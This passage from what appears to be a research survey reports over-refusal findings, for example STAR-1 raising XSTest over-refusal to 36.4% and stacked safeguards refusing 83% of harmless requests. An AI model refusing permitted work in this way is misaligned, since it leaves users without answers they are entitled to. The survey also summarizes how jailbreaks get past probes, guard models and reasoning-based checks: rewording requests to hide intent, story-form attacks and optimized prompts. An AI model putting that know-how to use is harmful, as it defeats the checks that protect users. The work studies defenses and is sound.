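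Copying the method into small open models has worked less well. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested STAR-1, an adaptation of deliberative alignment, on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. STAR-1 raised the share of openly harmful requests that the model handled safely from 72% to 100%, but it also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%. The form of the policy may be part of the problem. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that long, detailed rules made open models less helpful without consistently making them safer, and that short rules with worked cases did better.

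Pathmanathan and Huang found that small models often kept unsafe behaviors after being trained to reason like their larger teachers. When they sampled eight responses to each harmful request, more than half the responses were safe for many of the requests that had first received an unsafe answer. The unsafe responses had activations closer to those of the original model, before this training. Picking the response whose activations differed most from the original model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while picking one at random gave almost no benefit. However, the selection method lowered math scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by about 11%, and it requires generating eight responses to every request.

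### Recognizing harm and acting on it

The strongest argument for safety reasoning is that it can detect attacks disguised in ways nobody anticipated. Attacks rewritten as stories often got past the probe built for Gemini, whereas a model can reason about a story's purpose. The o1 example shows this can work, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea on 15 models, including chat and reasoning models. Harmful requests stated openly in the prompt rarely succeeded, even inside a 64,000-token document (5% on average). They then rewrote the requests so that the harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined several pieces of information. These versions succeeded on average 40% to 48% of the time in short prompts and 55% to 60% in the long documents. For GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model tested, the rates were 8% to 24% in short prompts and 18% to 25%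 in long ones.

The models could mostly infer a puzzle's purpose from its pieces. On harmless versions of the same puzzles, gpt-oss-20b worked out the purpose in 95% to 100% of cases. The models often failed at the next step, which was to check whether that purpose was acceptable.

A model may recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. *R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) studied small open reasoning models that, when asked directly, could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models. Two of them still complied with 80% and 83% of harmful requests. Adding a sentence that told them to judge each request before responding lowered these rates to 55% and 51%. Reasoning ability alone gave these models little protection, and they needed a prompt, or training such as deliberative alignment, to apply it to safety.

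### Does more reasoning time help?

Reasoning models can also use more computation on difficult requests. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to make them break a rule. When the rule was unambiguous, such as an instruction to ignore marked text while solving a math problem, the attack success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer.

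Longer reasoning gave little protection when an attacking model could rephrase harmful requests freely. At every level of computation, the attacker needed only a few attempts to find a wording that worked. It typically removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information that was still useful for the original purpose. In the phone example, the user could stop mentioning the daughter and ask how phones notify people about location sharing. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such questions may comply with the policy, which would make the test's grader stricter than the policy. If so, more reasoning can't stop these attacks, because the weakness is in the policy.

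They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. Attackers needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. When successful prompts were reused, they worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest, and nearly all of that drop came by the third level. More reasoning made attacks harder, but there were only 20 successful prompts for each level, so small differences between neighboring levels are unreliable.

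Open models show a similar split. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled how long 12 of them reasoned by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. QwQ-32B, whose prompt explicitly told it to ignore unwanted instructions planted in its input, ignored about 35% of them with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Extra reasoning made almost no difference on plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length.

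Reasoning time made a much larger difference in Fu and colleagues' tests of inferred harm. In the longest documents, raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort reduced attack success from 88% to 37%. They also read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b to see why attacks succeeded in documents of 16,000 tokens:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe responses | Complied without recognizing the harm | Warned but complied |
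|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognizing harm it had previously overlooked. This suggests that the results were mixed because extra reasoning helps when the model still has something to work out or a clear rule to apply, but does little when the request is already plain and the difficulty is deciding what counts as unsafe.

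What the model reasons about matters too. *RAPO* (2026) found that a larger share of the reasoning was about safety in refusals than in successful jailbreaks, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. Long reasoning about something else may make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In a pilot test in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), one open model complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was cut short and 80% when the prompt encouraged unusually long reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether longer thinking helps models deliberate about harmful requests.

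Longer reasoning also leaves a longer record, which developers can check for misapplied rules. Activations offer nothing so easy to read. The record is useful only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and BlueDot cautions that it sometimes doesn't. It can also be harmful in itself. If each token has at least a small probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, Wu and colleagues show that the chance of at least one such token in a chain of $L$ tokens is at least

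$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ = 1/10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Their measurements show the same trend, although it is less steep. When they judged only the reasoning, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. A model can therefore refuse properly and still expose harmful material to a user who can see its reasoning.

### Using a separate model to apply the policy

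A second model can do the policy reasoning instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models receive a written policy and some text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and return a label. Developers can change the policy by editing the prompt, whereas a model trained by deliberative alignment would need new training to learn a different one. Because a separate model answers the user, a jailbreak that diverts that model's reasoning doesn't automatically divert the check.

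In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to label each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the safeguard model. Training a model specifically to apply policies clearly helped, but the safeguard model still gave more than half of the texts at least one wrong label.

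The separate model must also read text that an attacker may have written. When OpenAI tested the safeguard models as chatbots, a use it advises against, the larger model resisted only 72.8% of attempts to override its instructions, and the smaller only 51.2%. They may resist more or fewer attempts when classifying text, but these scores are a reason to test for the same weakness there.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends the reasoning approach when developers lack enough examples, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or an explanation of the label matters more than speed. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, for its own products. Smaller, faster classifiers first flag the content that needs checking. In some cases, Safety Reasoner then runs in the background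 so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can intervene if the model finds something unsafe.

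## When does adding a second safeguard reduce risk?

Each safeguard described so far lets some harmful requests through, so developers use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the appeal with an example. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the risk is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if all ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is higher than with the single technique.

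The defense-in-depth argument has several premises. One is that no single safeguard is reliable enough, and the attacks that got past circuit breakers and probes support it. Another is that harm occurs only when every safeguard fails. That is true of filters that can each block a request, but not of a probe that only logs its alarms. A third is that a new safeguard leaves the existing ones working as well as before, which is doubtful when they act inside the same model. Finally, multiplying the failure rates requires the failures to be independent, meaning that one safeguard missing a request doesn't change the probability that another will miss it.

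Dung and Mai examined whether safeguards fail independently by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share human goals. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breakers and steering, was vulnerable to two of the seven: early deceptive tendencies, and safety training that generalizes in dangerous ways. They did not assess deliberative alignment. The most similar technique they assessed was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model rates another's answers against written rules. It was vulnerable to six conditions, including the two that threaten representation engineering. If deliberative alignment has the same six weaknesses, circuit breakers would compensate for four of them but share the other two.

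Dung and Mai's analysis gives modest support for combining activation-level controls with visible reasoning. They call it exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. It also focuses more on catastrophic failures of advanced systems than on jailbreaks of current ones.

### How correlation changes the result

For two safeguards that receive the same request, the effect of correlation is exact. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful requests that get past each safeguard on its own. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

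$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail with probability $p_1p_2$. The other term, the covariance of the two failures, is how much the actual probability of both failing exceeds that product.

Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests, so $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$. The square root is then 0.09. With $\rho = 0$, the share that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With $\rho = 0.6$, it is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first safeguard misses 100, and the benefit of adding the second depends on the correlation:

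| Correlation | Requests that get past both | Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

Correlation therefore reduces the gain from a second safeguard, but does not eliminate it unless the second safeguard misses every request the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.6, the second safeguard stops 36 requests that would otherwise have succeeded, rather than the 90 a developer would expect if they assumed independence.

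The correlation between two safeguards' failures can be misleading when one safeguard is much weaker than the other. If one misses 10% of requests and the other 40%, the correlation can't exceed 0.41, because the weaker one fails on many requests that the stronger one catches. At that maximum, the weaker safeguard catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so adding it doesn't reduce risk, even though a correlation of 0.41 may look moderate.

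On harmless requests, the errors accumulate, because a mistaken refusal by either safeguard denies the user an answer. Two independent safeguards that each refuse 5% of harmless requests will together refuse 9.75%. If their mistaken refusals are correlated, the combined rate falls to 6.9% at a correlation of 0.6 and to 5% with complete overlap. An ideal pair would miss different attacks but mistakenly refuse the same harmless requests, which is possible because overlap on one kind of error doesn't determine overlap on the other.

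The formula also assumes that neither safeguard changes what the other receives, which is usually untrue of steering and visible reasoning.

### Why different designs fail on the same cases

Engineers studied the same problem decades ago in software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Some systems ran several programs that separate teams had written for the same task, so that a mistake in one program would not make the whole system fail. Engineers hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

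Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random test cases in 1984. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

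The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the students had not copied one another's errors. Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers.

A mathematical model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains why this happens even if the teams have no contact at all. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe it, each input $x$ has a difficulty $\theta(x)$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that particular input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so for any one input they are independent. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

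$$E[\theta^2]=\big(E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the result if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two safeguards can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even if they share no defect. Suppose one harmful request in five is hard to recognize, and each safeguard misses half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% of all harmful requests. If they fail independently on hard requests, both miss a quarter of those, or 5% of the total, which is five times the 1% given by multiplying their overall failure rates. This happens because any request that one safeguard misses must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of missing it rather than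 10%.

Methods that find different things difficult can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model by giving each development method its own difficulty function:

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer inputs than it would if the two methods failed independently. In the example above, if the fifth of requests that are hard for one safeguard did not overlap with the fifth that are hard for the other, no request would get past both.

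Whether real methods differ that much is an empirical question. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) thought such differences unlikely between separately written programs but more plausible between ways of finding faults in one program, such as testing it and inspecting its code. Safeguards that screen requests resemble fault-finding methods, so there is some reason for optimism about pairing activation controls with visible reasoning. Reasoning may catch some of the story-form attacks that probes miss, but both will probably struggle to catch a request reworded to remove every sign of bad intent.

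Using diverse programs can improve reliability even when their failures aren't independent. Researchers calculated how reliable every possible group of three of Knight and Leveson's programs would be under majority voting. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, these groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were considerably less reliable than some individual programs. The average benefit is therefore weak evidence about any particular combination, which has to be tested itself.

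The analogy with software fails when there is an attacker. A reactor's control program receives whatever conditions arise, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that defeat every safeguard. The safeguards' failures may therefore be much more correlated on requests designed to get through than on the ordinary harmful requests used to measure them.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap among seven safeguards under attack. They put the safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, and tested them on 100 harmful behaviors. Two of the safeguards are probes, but none steers activations or involves visible reasoning, so the results bear only indirectly on combining activation steering with visible reasoning.

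Automated searches optimized prompts against each safeguard separately. The table shows the success rates of two such searches and the share of 100 harmless requests that Vicuna failed to answer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, main search | Attack success, alternative search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
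| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations at layer 8 | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations at layer 16 | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers four altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
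| Guard model | Uses a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier on prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard | | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | | 2% | not reported | 83% |

People often say that two safeguards "fail together" without specifying what they mean. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three possibilities:

- **The same behaviors are vulnerable.** An attacker optimizes different prompts against each safeguard, and the same harmful behaviors get through both.
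- **The same input gets through.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt and both miss it. The formula above describes this case.
- **The whole stack fails.** An attacker optimizes prompts against all the safeguards running together.

Tests for whether two safeguards share weaknesses can give very different answers depending on whether they count failures by behavior or by wording. One wording of a dangerous request might get past the filter but not the guard, while another gets past the guard but not the filter. Each safeguard then fails on that behavior when used alone, even though neither wording would get past the two together.

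#### The same behaviors

Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlation between vulnerable behaviors ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, using different random starting points. The behaviors that succeeded in one run correlated with those that succeeded in another at 0.620 on average. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, which is too small to be meaningful given that the three control estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence that they share weaknesses.

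The safeguards' failures are probably correlated because behaviors differ in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some behaviors are easy to get from Vicuna and others are hard, whichever safeguard is present. Adjusting for how often each behavior got through with no safeguard lowered the average correlation between pairs of safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method attributed 83% of the original correlation to difficulty.

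Errors in judging the answers could also have distorted the correlations. An AI grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and when it judged the same text repeatedly, 4.7% of pairs of judgments disagreed. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore used the majority of five judgments. One of the two researchers labeled 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult cases. With these labels in place of the grader's, the attack success rates were up to six percentage points higher, but no pair without the guard exceeded the control.

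If two safeguards each fail on 74% of behaviors and their failures are independent, both fail on 55%. With a correlation of 0.62, both fail on about 67%, so the second safeguard helps much less than it would if the failures were independent. The control's similar correlation shows that this overlap can arise without any weakness specific to the pair. It does not show that the safeguards are independent, which would require a correlation near 0.

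The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11. These are close to zero, but they aren't good evidence that the guard fails independently of the others, because it blocked so many of these prompts that few failures were left to compare.

#### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave all seven safeguards the same 800 optimized prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe now had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so this did not reveal a shared blind spot. Because both had passed along Vicuna's own answers, each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. A test of overlap should therefore include the undefended model to identify safeguards that have no effect.

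How much protection the middle-layer probe adds depends on the prompts. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the main search had optimized against it. The optimization had moved every prompt's score into the range that the probe treated as safe. Using the probe's 11% miss rate on plain requests in the formula would therefore greatly overestimate the protection it adds under attack.

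Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed without it, and its failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

#### The whole stack

Optimized prompts succeeded on 3% of behaviors with the guard alone and 2% with all seven safeguards running, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The other six safeguards therefore added no measurable protection, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 26% to 83%.

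Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards together had an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the perturbation aggregator alone, the best of the six. But the combination again refused far more harmless requests, 82% compared with 20% for the aggregator alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, including the two probes, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

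A developer who had only tested the six safeguards separately might predict their combined attack success rate by counting the behaviors that got past every one of them. This gives 47%, which is 10 percentage points too low. Chance probably explains part of such gaps, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. The method counts a behavior as protected if any one of six separate searches failed, and a search can fail through bad luck. By the calculation above, two searches with no safeguard would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviors, even though each succeeds on 74%. The prediction for the pair of probes was also 67%, and the measured rate was 75%, so luck could account for that entire gap.

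Nobody optimized the harmless requests, so luck in the search can't explain the results on them. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one refused 60 of the 100 requests. Together they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The result was the same in all three runs. On 400 requests from OR-Bench, which sound more alarming, the refusal rate predicted from the individual tests was 90%, but the combined safeguards refused 99.5%.

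The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model generates its answer. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. Steering and safety reasoning also change how the model generates its answer, so their combined over-refusal rate may be just as hard to predict from their separate rates.

#### A different search changes the ranking

The guard provided almost no protection against Alotaibi and Ahmed's alternative search, which had about one-thirtieth of the main search's budget. The alternative search's prompts got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with a 22% success rate with no safeguard at all. The guard classified many of these prompts as harmless. It had looked like the only safeguard worth keeping when tested against the main search, whose prompts got past it 3% of the time.

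The refusal-priming prompt had the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the main search but cut the alternative search's success rate from 22% to 7%. This result supports layering better than any of the correlations do, because a developer may face both kinds of prompt and each safeguard handles one. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the two safeguards together, and the refusal-priming prompt caused more refusals of harmless requests than any other safeguard.

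The method also can detect overlap only when safeguards fail fairly often. On Llama 2, the main search succeeded on about 15% of behaviors with no safeguard, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for any comparison. Developers with strong safeguards would have the same difficulty because they would see too few failures to tell whether their safeguards fail together. Both models tested are also small and date from 2023.

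### Fixed rules and AI judges

Two safeguards sometimes fail almost independently, so the rate at which both fail is close to the product of their individual failure rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found such a pair among safeguards for AI agents. These agents can take actions such as deleting a database, so developers often check each proposed action before it runs. Yang compared 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, with four language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

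| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges failed together almost five times as often as independence predicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

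$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{both}}}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}.$$

Two independent safeguards score 2, and two equally accurate ones that always fail together score 1. The earlier pair, with miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.6, scores ln 0.064 / ln 0.1 = 1.19. Yang counted an action as caught only if a safeguard stopped it outright, and found that two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

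A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it would add to other safeguards. When Yang added the rules to a group of three judges, the rules caught 17 to 28 dangerous actions that the group had missed, depending on which judges were in it. A fourth judge, added instead of the rules, caught 0 to 13. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but caught two or three that each group of judges had missed.

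These results do not establish that rules and judges are independent. Yang detected no correlation between them, but there were too few joint failures to rule one out, and a test for independence that Yang specified in advance failed. On another team's collection of risky code, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they were not written for, so they would add little there even if they were independent of the judges.

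Nobody optimized the actions to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, so only the judge could catch it.

The rules do not use a language model, which probably explains why they overlapped so little with the judges. Activation controls and visible reasoning detect harm in different ways but depend on the same network, so their overlap may fall between that of Yang's two kinds of pair.

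## Is the decision made in the visible reasoning or before it?

Whether a probe and visible reasoning miss the same requests depends partly on when the model decides to refuse or comply. If the decision is already fixed in the activations when the model finishes reading the prompt, and the reasoning only justifies it, then a probe on those activations and a monitor on the reasoning would measure the same decision. A request that led to the wrong decision would tend to get past both. If the model instead decides as it writes, the reasoning can correct a bad start, and the two safeguards are more likely to catch different requests.

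Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about when a model decides whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora predict refusal from the first token of the reasoning and conclude that the rest of the reasoning rarely matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influences whether a model refuses. Both studies include Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so differences between models can't fully explain the apparent disagreement.

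### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful prompts, nearly all of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. They chose hard prompts because the better models already refuse almost everything on the standard benchmarks. Each model responded once to each prompt, and four safety classifiers voted on whether its final answer was a refusal. Ri and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict that vote from the last layer's activation at the first token of the reasoning.

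They measured the probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Suppose two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answered prompts score 0.6 and 0.1. The refused prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for harmful and harmless prompts pooled, along with a control given only the first word the model wrote.

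| Model | AUROC from the activation | AUROC from the word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.939 | 0.601 |

Ri and colleagues report a lower range, 0.84 to 0.95, as their main result, presumably because it comes from testing on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is harder. When the two are pooled, a probe could do fairly well just by recognizing harmful prompts. That can't be the main explanation for the pooled scores, since the models' behavior followed harmfulness only loosely. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-20b refused 44.9% of the harmless ones in the main test set.

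The first word of the reasoning was nearly useless for predicting refusal, though it helped slightly for gpt-oss-20b. This is probably because reasoning tends to open with an agreeable word such as "Okay" whether or not the model goes on to refuse, as *First Token Matters* (2026) found. At that point, a reader would learn almost nothing from the text, but a probe could already make a good prediction.

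Probes at 20 positions within the prompt predicted the outcome poorly through most of the request and much better at its end. The signal therefore seems to form just before the model starts writing.

### How far the reasoning moves the outcome

Ri and colleagues also measured how much the outcome still varies once the reasoning is under way. For each prompt they generated eight chains of reasoning, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

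$$4q(1-q).$$

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 4 × 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.44, the smallest value above 0. The average was below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the reasoning, so all eight answers must have agreed in more than half of cases.

Ri and colleagues take the agreement among answers given at the 20% mark to mean that later reasoning rarely changes an early decision. But this agreement shows only that the opening settles what the model would answer if it stopped there. Showing that the remaining 80% changes nothing would require comparing those answers with the ones given at the end of the same chain.

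Comparing the models with and without reasoning is more direct. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each condition and labeled the prompt by what most of the responses did. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label when reasoning was switched on, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where labels changed, mostly one kind of error became less common and the other more common. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant with both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both.

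Finally, Ri and colleagues looked at places where the reasoning seemed to switch between refusing and complying. Three language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of reasoning chains contained at least one swing from one side to the other. To test whether a swing mattered, the researchers cut the reasoning just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. A change from 97 refusals to 96 would mean the swing had little effect on the outcome, while a rise from 60 to 90 would mean it had made refusal much more likely.

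The models can change their answers through written reasoning, but they seldom do. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters happened when at least 95% of the sampled answers already fell on one side. Of the swings that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

### Fixing the reasoning and resampling the answer

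Yamaguchi and colleagues started with 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For their main comparison, they added 500 borderline prompts because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals. Each of four models wrote five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain, or 25 answers per prompt. A grading model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

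They then compared two standard deviations, one across all 25 answers to a prompt and the other across the five answers that share a chain of reasoning. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain, because the choice of chain fully determines the outcome. These are the averages over all prompts:

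| Model | Across all answers to a prompt | Within one chain of reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of the reduction is an artifact of sample size. Five answers often happen to agree where 25 would not, even if the chain of reasoning has no effect. When scores are all 0 or 1 and one outcome is rare, the smaller sample alone could lower the average standard deviation by up to about 60%. Sample size can't explain the 93% reduction in gpt-oss-20b, or the group of prompts in every model for which the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to about 0.

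There is good evidence that the visible reasoning affects the decision for prompts where one chain of reasoning always ends in refusal and another always ends in compliance. A model's activations while it reads a given prompt are the same every time, because chance enters only when software picks the first token of the reasoning. Something after the prompt must therefore have made the difference.

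Yamaguchi and colleagues next looked for where in the reasoning this happens. They randomly selected 32 prompts per model from those whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain, then regenerated the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times from the end of each sentence. Variation in the outcome often vanished after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but shrank gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20b.

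The wording of that first sentence could determine whether the distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, refused a request. When asked for insulting comments about a classmate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused all 15 times if its reasoning opened by noting that the user was asking for such comments. Its average compliance score was 0.99 if the reasoning opened by treating the comments as something it needed to write. The same openings gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.93 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which imitates the same larger model. Both may have inherited a link between certain opening phrases and refusal from the larger model, which Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test.

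If the opening sentence of the reasoning determines whether the model refuses, the model has hardly deliberated. It wrote that sentence without weighing any rules, and the wording may be due to chance. The reasoning text can therefore strongly influence refusal without the model using it to think about safety.

### Do the two studies conflict?

These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the prediction figures average over all prompts, while the strongest causal evidence comes from a selected minority. For example, out of 100 prompts, a model might always refuse 30 and always answer another 30. On the remaining 40, its reasoning could go either way and ends in refusal half the time. A probe at the first token gives high scores to the prompts the model always refuses and low scores to those it always answers. The best it can do with the other 40 is give them all the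 same middling score.

Pairing each of the 50 refusals with each of the 50 compliances gives 2,500 pairs. The probe ranks 2,100 of them correctly and ties on the 400 pairs in which both prompts are undecided. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 2,300/2,500 = 0.92. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances) is 80%. Ri and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 76% to 88%, which are compatible with a model that decides a large minority of cases while it reasons.

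The size of that minority depends on the model and the prompts. If the answers to each prompt were either unanimous or evenly split, the standard deviations that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured across all answers would imply split answers on about 42% of prompts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 9% for gpt-oss-20b. Real prompts lie between these extremes, so the share of prompts with some disagreement is probably higher for both models. Even so, gpt-oss-20b's outcome on most prompts does not depend on which chain of thought it happens to write.

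A consistent outcome doesn't prove an early decision because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could work out its answer during the reasoning and reach the same one every time. The comparison with reasoning switched off partly addresses this objection, since most prompts kept their label without any reasoning.

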